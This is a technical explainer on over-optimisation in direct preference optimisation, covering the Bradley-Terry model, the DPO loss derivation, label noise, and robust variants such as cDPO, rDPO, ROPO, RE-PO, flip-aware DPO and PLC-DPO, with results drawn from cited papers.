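# Over-optimisation in direct preference training: label noise, early stopping and checkpoint selection

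## How direct preference training works and what over-optimisation means

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Developers use it near the end of training, after the model has learned from a large body of text and then learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure at the time. RLHF trains a separate reward model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high scores. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

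The method is still widely used. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a mixture that includes it. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but not the best one.

With more training, a DPO model can fit its training comparisons more and more closely while the answers it writes get worse. This well-known fault is called over-optimisation. To see how it could happen, one needs to know what the training minimises.

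### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Direct preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels may come from people or, as in most recent DPO work, from a strong language model. They record which response was preferred, but not by how much.

To get from wins to something a model can learn, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is then

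$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward lead of 1 raises the higher-reward response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Chess Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that DPO improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 176 Elo points over its starting point. That amounts to winning 73.3% of comparisons, or a reward lead of almost exactly 1.

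The formula makes some strong assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that it assumes only differences in reward matter and preferences are transitive (if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C). Real preferences can be circular, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Annotators also disagree with each other, which a single reward function cannot represent.

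The theory behind DPO already includes some label noise, meaning labels that do not match the preference they are meant to record. Under Bradley-Terry, labels sometimes favour the response with the lower reward. At a reward lead of 1, about 27% of them will do so, even if no annotator misreads anything. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the Bradley-Terry formula as a model of noisy labels, with an extra constant that sets how noisy they are.

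### From the objective to the loss

RLHF starts from an objective with two parts. The trained model $\pi$ should write responses with high reward, and it should stay near the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it was before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

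The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses that the trained model generates. The number beta sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution. Write the KL divergence as an average, divide everything by beta and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/t(x,y)\big)$, where

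$$t(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

That would be a KL divergence too if $t$ were a probability distribution. It isn't, since it does not sum to 1, but dividing it by its own sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, makes it one. The expression is now a KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is

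$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A small beta makes that factor grow very steeply. At beta = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by $e^5$, about 148.

Unfortunately nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the same equation for the reward:

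$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and Bradley-Terry only ever uses the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. What remains is a probability for each label, written entirely in terms of the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and the reference model, and DPO maximises that probability by ordinary gradient descent. Beta times the change in a response's log-probability, measured from the reference model, is its implicit reward:

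$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the pairs. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin.

### One pair, worked through

Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected response by 3. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so the chosen response is now $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as under the reference model. With beta = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the margin is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

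The gradient of the loss for this pair is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\;\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}.$$

A training step therefore pushes up the probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Here the margin is 0.5, so the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$, down from 0.5 at the start. Lambert describes this weight as "how wrong" the model is about the pair. The weight is above one half when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and it shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

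The weight shrinks but never reaches zero. At a margin of 1 it is 0.269, and at a margin of 5 it is still 0.007. No finite margin minimises the loss for a single pair.

Beta controls how quickly this fading happens. The pair above has a gap of 5 nats between the two changes in log-probability. At beta = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, this gap would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.076, so the pair would have little further influence. At 0.01, the lowest value in the core grid of Mahadik and colleagues, it would give a margin of 0.05 and a weight of 0.488, so the pair would have almost as much influence as on the first step. A small beta therefore lets the model move further from the reference.

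The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it is also 0.474 when the chosen response has *lost* 1 nat and the rejected one has lost 6.

DPO's loss also has no explicit KL penalty. In RLHF, the trainer computes this penalty on fresh responses throughout training, but DPO generates no responses while it trains. Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO's KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but not during the training that leads to it, and that this is why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF.

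### Steps, checkpoints and two kinds of score

A training step is one update of the model's parameters, computed on a small batch of pairs. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64, and one of their datasets, a collection of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, has 170,000 pairs, so an epoch over the full set would take about 2,660 steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one step. Early stopping means ending the run before the planned last step, or keeping a checkpoint from before that step.

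One common measure of a checkpoint's quality is held-out loss, which is the DPO loss computed on preference pairs that the developer kept out of training. It takes little compute because the responses already exist and the model only has to assign them probabilities. But Mahadik and colleagues found that it is a poor guide to the quality of what the model writes.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. It takes more work to measure, since the model has to generate responses and a judge has to compare them, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the baseline. In the original DPO experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time. In a separate comparison with an RLHF model's summaries, human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54%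 of the time with a prompt that asked about conciseness and 47% with a simpler prompt. The 11-point spread across these judgments is large compared with the changes people try to detect between checkpoints.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

The two scores correspond to two different failures. Overfitting means fitting the training pairs in ways that do not carry over to new pairs, and it shows up as worse prediction of held-out labels. Over-optimisation is further training that improves the training objective while the quality of generated responses falls. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes it in nearly the same way and adds that the model can end up worse than it was before DPO. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), attributes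 overfitting to training data that are too narrow for the eventual test, and over-optimisation to relying too heavily on a signal that differs from the real goal.

People often use the two words as if they were interchangeable. They aren't, and either failure can occur without the other.

A model can overfit without being over-optimised, partly because of how the loss is calculated. Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly with a margin of 0.5 and the other 30 wrongly with a margin of −0.5. The mean loss is 0.624. If further training makes every margin ten times as large, the model still ranks the same 70 pairs correctly, but the mean loss rises to 1.507 because the loss is much higher for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. This increase can happen even if the model's own writing has not deteriorated.

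Real runs show the pattern too. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an example from supervised fine-tuning, which uses a different loss, in models that carry out tasks over many turns. Held-out loss rose from step 600 onwards, but for two of the edited versions of the training data, average accuracy on four benchmarks was highest at the last step, 1,396. For a third version, accuracy peaked at step 600, so the rising loss was accompanied by lower accuracy in some runs but not in others.

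In an example of the opposite case, the reference model gives the chosen and rejected responses to a held-out prompt a probability of 0.2 each, and a third, poor response 0.6. After training, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97 respectively. At beta = 0.1, the margin has risen from 0 to 0.07 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.659, so the model predicts the label better, but it now writes the poor response 97% of the time. The example is contrived (real responses have tiny probabilities, and there are vastly more than three), but it shows that held-out loss can improve while the responses users get become worse, because the loss depends only on the two listed responses per prompt.

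### How researchers came to measure it

Over-optimisation without overfitting also appears in the first careful measurement of over-optimisation, which came before DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far a language model can be optimised against a learned reward model before its true quality drops. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

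The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Repetition did not help: four passes over the same comparisons when training the proxy left the gold score where one pass had put it, whereas one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

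The proxy stayed fixed during optimisation, so its ability to predict held-out labels could not have changed, which rules out overfitting during the run. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample.

The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors, yet the gold score still declined. Wrong labels are therefore not necessary for over-optimisation, at least when there is an explicit reward model. Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens if the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, with the gold reward normally distributed and the noise either normal or tightly bounded. Optimisation then partly selects for noise, in proportion to the noise's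 share of the total variance, but the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy. Noise of that kind slows progress but cannot reverse it. They attributed the reversal mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as very long answers scored by a model that had learned that longer is better. These results do not settle the later dispute about DPO, because independent noise in a score is different from swapped labels in a dataset.

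They also found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did. The score levelled off sooner but was no higher at a given distance from the starting model. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings.

Aouad and colleagues recently ran the same kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find out how much optimisation a given dataset can support. They conclude that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that result carries over, doubling a preference dataset allows very little extra optimisation.

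DPO, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, removed the explicit reward model, but it still appears to over-optimise without a separate scorer to exploit. In their experiments, win rate dipped slightly towards the end of training, and they asked in their closing discussion whether this was over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) gave a fairly clear answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, where they found the same rise and fall in DPO and two related methods, sometimes within the first epoch.

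### Four views of the late decline

Most explanations and remedies proposed since then reflect one of four views. Some researchers blame the labels. They argue that late in training the model fits pairs that are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent, and that cleaner data or a noise-tolerant loss would fix this. Others blame the objective, which they say would go wrong even with perfect labels because it constrains only a gap between two responses and because coverage (how well the responses in the data include those the trained model would produce) is always thin. A third group is less concerned with the cause and recommends stopping early or keeping an intermediate checkpoint. A fourth holds that training to the last step does little harm when beta and the learning rate are sensible. These views differ on what causes the late decline and on whether anyone can identify the best checkpoint, and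 answering one question does not answer the other. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of choosing a checkpoint in supervised training. Across 75 runs, the median gap in accuracy between a run's best and worst checkpoints was 3.5 percentage points, but with a limited validation set, the checkpoint that scores best may owe part of its score to chance.

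## The view that wrong and inconsistent labels are the cause

Researchers who blame the labels start from DPO's gradient weight, which gives the most influence to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. This makes sense if the labels are right, but if they are wrong, the pairs that should have the least influence get the most, and their influence grows as the model improves. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this weighting aggressive and warn that it can amplify noise.

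### How flipped pairs come to dominate

Suppose a model has learned the true preferences well and favours the better response in every pair by 3 units of implicit reward. Where the label is correct, the margin is 3 and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-3) = 0.047$. Where an annotator picked the wrong response, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.953. If the flip rate $\epsilon$, the share of pairs with swapped labels, is 20%, the correct pairs have a total gradient weight of 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.038 and the flipped pairs have 0.2 × 0.953 = 0.191, about five times as much.

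How much harm this does depends on whether the pairs share features. Take a dataset in which the better response is always the more polite one, and a model that can adjust only how strongly it favours politeness. Training then settles at the margin $m$ where the two pulls balance:

$$0.8\,\sigma(-m) = 0.2\,\sigma(m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39.$$

At this margin the model gives the polite response an 80% chance of winning, which is how often it wins in the data. The noise has lowered the model's confidence without changing which response it ranks higher. A model with a margin of 3 is overconfident for these data, and training on the flipped pairs reduces its margin.

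More generally, if the labels favour a response with probability $q$, DPO's best margin is $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, as Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Liang and colleagues show that random flips at rate $\epsilon$ turn a true preference probability $p$ into $p + \epsilon(1-2p)$. With 20% flips, a 90% preference becomes a 74% one, and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The margin keeps its sign as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so on this account random flips should weaken the model's preferences rather than reverse them.

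But training can adjust far more than one number in a language model. The model can use names, numbers and odd phrases to distinguish individual prompts and responses, so training can change the margin of one pair without much affecting the others. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so a model that can distinguish every pair will eventually fit every label, including the wrong ones. In the politeness example, learning the real preference reduces the mean loss from 0.693 to 0.500. Only memorising individual pairs can remove the remaining 0.500, which is 72% of the initial loss.

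This explains why the damage would come late. Learning a shared feature improves the model's fit to many pairs, so gradient descent should learn it before the peculiarities of single pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, cite earlier work that found this order in deep neural networks, and they rely on it in the design of their method. Liang and colleagues looked for something similar in DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Flipped and unflipped pairs had similar losses, and the gap between them narrowed from the first epoch to the second, as it would if the model were memorising the flips. However, they measured the second epoch against a different reference model (the one from the end of the first epoch), which may account for some of the narrowing.

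Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label can favour the worse response by chance, even if no one has made a mistake. The model being trained can memorise these labels too, and cleaning the data would not remove them because they record honest judgements.

### Kinds of label noise and how common they are

Papers usually put the noise rate at 20–40%. Liang and colleagues report that range from earlier studies of human and AI annotators, and Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give it as the share of pairs that may be corrupted or inconsistent. Neither group measured it. The figure is also hard to interpret, because disagreement is much easier to observe than error. Two careful annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model will disagree on 39% of pairs where one response's reward is higher by 1, although neither has made a mistake.

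Random flips, the simplest kind of noise, happen when someone misclicks or stops paying attention, so they have nothing to do with the content of the pair. A model can't predict them, so its error rate on held-out labels is an upper limit on how common they are. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with plain DPO on HH Golden, a set of 42,500 dialogue pairs. It predicted 98.9% of held-out labels correctly, so at most about 1% of the labels in that dataset are random flips. On UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs built from scores that language models gave to each response, their best result was 78.9%, from an 8-billion-parameter model. They had removed the closest pairs from the test set, so at most about 21% of the labels on the clearer pairs are random flips. The true rate may be much lower, since the model surely made some mistakes of its own.

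High accuracy does not prove that labels are good, though. Xu and colleagues point out that the chosen and rejected responses in HH Golden come from distinct distributions. A model may therefore score well just by telling the two kinds of text apart.

Ambiguous pairs are more common. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used UltraFeedback's own scores to find pairs whose two responses were nearly equal. The gap was below 0.5 in 7,387 pairs (12%), below 1 in 18,653 (31%) and below 1.5 in 30,653 (50%). They also say that about half the pairs have a gap below 1, but their own counts don't support this. The filtering by Xu and colleagues doesn't support it either, since they removed pairs with a gap of 0.5 or less and lost about 18,700. The label on a near-tie is nearly random, so the right margin is about zero, but a model that memorises the pair will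 learn a much larger one.

Real disagreement between annotators looks the same in a dataset as labelling error but has a different origin. MultiPref, a human-labelled dataset, records which of its 227 annotators gave each label, so researchers can study how people differ. Cao and colleagues estimated each annotator's reliability and found a large reliable majority and a tail of people whose labels fitted the model poorly. Their method cannot distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual tastes. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, checked whether disagreement shows up in the DPO margin. Their method uses the margin to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for treating a pair as a tie. On MultiPref this weight averaged 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most of them called a tie. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences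 are small.

The chance of a wrong label can also vary from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues argue that a single flip rate for a whole dataset is unrealistic, since long or difficult responses are harder to compare. If the errors also mostly go in one direction, they create a bias that more data will not average out.

### Length as a spurious signal

Length is the best-studied example. Suppose annotators pick the longer response in 60% of pairs although the extra length adds nothing. For a model that uses only length, the best margin is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of the longer response. At beta = 0.1 that is a gap of 4.05 nats, so the odds of writing the longer response over the shorter one rise by a factor of 58. This model has memorised nothing, and it would predict held-out labels better than chance because they have the same bias.

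In their 2024 experiments on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues measured how closely the implicit reward tracks length. They had each trained model write responses $y$ to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line,

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \text{error},$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\gamma$ is the change in log-probability per unit of length. They repeated this for every model size and checkpoint and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation that length alone accounts for. It was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion. It was also higher at every size when the KL budget was small, meaning that beta kept the model close to the reference.

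They suggest that limited capacity explains both patterns. Length is easy to detect, whereas detecting accuracy or relevance takes a more capable model. A weak model, or one that is not allowed to change much, will therefore get most of its improvement from length, and may go on rewarding it far beyond the lengths in the training data. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

Length does not explain the late decline very well. The models relied on length most when they had moved least from the reference model, but the decline occurs when they have moved far from it. Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction for length. It achieved a better length-adjusted win rate, but it still over-optimised, perhaps more than without the correction. Other biases may contribute, but they are harder to find because they can't be measured by counting tokens.

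### Preferences that no single score can represent

Labels can be inconsistent even when every annotator is careful and unbiased. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each annotator's ranking is consistent. DPO gives every response one implicit reward, and no three numbers can reproduce this pattern. Its lowest possible loss is 0.693, from scoring all three responses equally, while a predictor that treats each comparison separately could reach 0.637.

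Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a measurement. Write $f(y_1,y_2)$ for the log-odds that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. Under Bradley-Terry the log-odds are a difference between two rewards, so they cancel around any triangle of responses. The sum

$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1)$$

is then zero. Triangle-curl is the average of this sum squared, over random triples of responses to the same prompt. It is zero exactly when some set of rewards fits the preferences. In the example above each term is log 2 = 0.693, so the sum is 2.08.

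Random label flips can create triangle-curl even when preferences are not cyclic. If three responses have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the log-odds are 2 for the first over the second, 2 for the second over the third, and 4 for the first over the third, which is consistent because 2 + 2 = 4. Flipping 20% of the labels at random changes the log-odds to 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The first two now add up to about 1.97 instead of 1.32, so no rewards fit all three. Flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so a dataset can violate Bradley-Terry even if the underlying preferences obey it.

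Wills and colleagues then ask how much this costs. They define excess loss as the amount by which DPO's loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, and they prove that the smallest excess loss a class of models can reach is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,(\text{approximation error}) + \tfrac{1}{24}\,(\text{triangle-curl}).$$

The approximation error is the squared gap between the best reward differences and the closest ones the model can express. A larger network can shrink this error towards zero, but it cannot reduce the triangle-curl, which is a property of the preferences. If all preference probabilities and model predictions stay some distance from 0 and 1, there is also a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl. Training on a finite dataset adds an estimation error.

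The paper is purely theoretical and leaves a practical way to estimate triangle-curl for future work. An estimate will require data with several pairs per prompt, because a single pair can't form a triangle. If a dataset has only one pair per prompt, a flexible model can fit every label, however circular the population's preferences are. The floor doesn't change during training, so it can explain why DPO falls short of perfect prediction, but the model getting worse needs a separate explanation, such as memorising.

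### Changing the loss to allow for flips

The oldest remedies assume that a known share of labels is wrong and build that share into the loss. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$, so that $\ell(-m)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. Label smoothing, or cDPO, mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) + \epsilon\,\ell(-m).$$

In cDPO, the gradient weight is $\sigma(-m) - \epsilon$, which reaches zero at a finite margin (1.39 when $\epsilon = 0.2$). Above that margin, the gradient pushes the margin back down, which limits memorisation. But cDPO does not correct wrong labels. A model that memorises a flipped pair will still prefer the worse response, though with 80% confidence instead of near certainty. When pairs share features, label noise already lowers the best margin, and smoothing lowers it further. With 20% of labels flipped, adding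 20% smoothing reduces the best margin from 1.39 to 0.75.

The debiased loss, rDPO, subtracts the swapped term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m) - \epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

This undoes the flips on average. Suppose the true label gives margin $m$. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the annotator records it correctly and the loss is as above. With probability $\epsilon$ the annotator records the opposite, and $m$ changes sign. In the average over both cases, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, while those in $\ell(m)$ add up to

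$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2}{1-2\epsilon}\,\ell(m) = \ell(m),$$

the ordinary DPO loss on the true label. Unfortunately, the average is no help for a pair that appears once. Since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, the loss on one recorded label is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \ell(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\,m.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this loss is $\ell(m) - m/3$, which has no lower limit: it is −0.95 at a margin of 3 and −10 at a margin of 30. The derivation assumes that flipped copies of the same comparison, or of very similar ones, will pull in the opposite direction. Once the model can distinguish a pair from the others, nothing opposes that pair's gradient. The pair's gradient weight never falls below 1/3, whereas under plain DPO it approaches zero as the margin grows. So rDPO corrects the bias from flips that share features with correct pairs, but it pushes the model harder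 towards memorising than plain DPO does.

The table below compares gradient weights at $\epsilon = 0.2$. A margin of −3 means that the model ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one, and a negative weight means that training on the pair moves the model away from the pair's label. The next part explains the last two rows.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
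| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| ROPO ($\alpha = 14$) | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| RE-PO and flip-aware DPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Experiments have given conflicting results for cDPO and rDPO. When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback without adding noise, cDPO's win rate was 76.3% and plain DPO's was 90.6%. Qu and colleagues trained with 20–40% of the labels flipped and had GPT-5.1 compare each method's answers with plain DPO's. cDPO won only 11–19% of those comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that cDPO did better than plain DPO when they trained a 1-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. At flip rates from 10% to 40%, cDPO won 66–68% of comparisons with the starting model, and plain DPO won 56–65%. Results for rDPO are better on the whole. In Qu and colleagues' tests, it won 41–54% of comparisons with plain DPO, and many of the rest were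 ties. Qu and colleagues trained for a single epoch, which may have left little time for memorising.

Both methods also need a value for $\epsilon$. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO tolerates noise only if this value matches the true flip rate, which nobody knows in practice. cDPO tolerates noise only at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing.

### Filtering pairs and correcting labels

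Newer methods try to find out which labels are wrong. ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, alternates between training with a noise-tolerant loss and discarding the pairs with the highest loss. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\ell(m) + \frac{4\alpha^2}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m),$$

where $\alpha$ (14 in their main experiments) sets the balance between the ordinary DPO loss and a second term that never exceeds a fixed value. The gradient weight peaks near a margin of zero and falls when the model disagrees strongly with a label, as the table shows. The loss also makes flipped pairs easier to spot. In the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, 60% really had flipped labels, against 34% for the DPO loss. Even so, two in every five pairs that ROPO would discard were correctly labelled. To recover some of the lost prompts, the method has the model write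 new responses to them and pairs each with one of the original responses, labelling the new one as rejected.

On TL;DR with 40% of labels flipped, ROPO raised Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries from 49.6% to 75.8%. With no added flips, it raised the win rate from 63.0% to 79.0%, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the original data must contain a lot of noise. That does not follow, because ROPO also trains on newly written responses, which could help even with perfect labels. In their ablation on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, ROPO's noise-tolerant loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%. On the original labels, however, the loss alone scored 89.2%, below plain DPO's 90.6%. If noise in the original UltraFeedback labels were doing much harm, the noise-tolerant loss should have helped.

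RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, estimates the probability that each label is correct. It starts from an assumed reliability $\eta$ for the annotator and combines this with the model's own prediction $p = \sigma(m)$:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

The loss is then $w\,\ell(m) + (1-w)\,\ell(-m)$, and the annotator's reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels. With $\eta = 0.8$ and a margin of −3, $w$ is 0.17. Flip-aware DPO, from Xu and colleagues, instead estimates a separate flip probability $\epsilon$ for every pair, using the lengths of the responses, the probabilities the model gives them and their implicit rewards. Its loss is

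$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p)\big].$$

Although the two losses look different, a little algebra shows that they have the same gradient when $\epsilon = 1-\eta$. The weight in both cases is

$$\frac{(1-2\epsilon)\,p\,(1-p)}{\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p}.$$

The methods differ only in where the flip probability comes from. In the formula, the weight is positive as long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, so a pair with a noisy label still pulls training towards that label, though very weakly. RE-PO's analysis is therefore wrong to claim that the loss reverses the direction of training for a noisy label. Xu and colleagues correctly state that the direction reverses only when the estimated flip probability exceeds 0.5.

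Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on preference data with no added label flips. They used the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% with Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training on MultiPref, with a separate reliability for each annotator, brought gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points. These gains are better evidence that noise in real labels is harmful than any test with artificial flips. But the largest gain, with Mistral-7B, appeared only when the assumed reliability started at 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 all gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%.

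Flip-aware DPO shows the largest gains with artificial noise. On HH Golden with 40% of labels flipped, its win rate against the starting model was 78.6%, compared with 26.9% for plain DPO and 54.1% for the next-best method. The test suited the method because Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of formula that it fits, though they limited the method to length features. On the original UltraFeedback labels, its win rate was 66.9% and plain DPO's was 67.0%.

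Qu and colleagues use a small neural network to set each pair's weight from its implicit rewards. They train the network without clean labels, using a consistency test: the model should rank two responses the same way after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. After training on TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, their model won 61.6% of comparisons with plain DPO, and the network gave unflipped pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40% of labels flipped, those averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished the two groups. The model still won 41% of comparisons there and lost 17%, but detecting wrong labels cannot explain much of that lead.

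PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, adds a third possibility. A pair may be clean, flipped or a tie, and the method gives each a weight $q$ that depends on how the pair's margin compares with the recent average. The loss is

$$q_{\text{clean}}\,\ell(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big),$$

and the last term discourages a large margin in either direction. Training starts with plain DPO and blends in this loss later, mostly for pairs where one weight clearly dominates. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO on average. In the same comparison rDPO won 55.5%, RE-PO 49.2% and ROPO 46.7%, so two methods that clearly beat DPO in their own papers did slightly worse than it here. The main judge was a reward model. On 80 prompts where PLC-DPO had won 76.9% by that judge, it won 61.3% when Anthropic's Claude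 Sonnet 4.6 did the judging.

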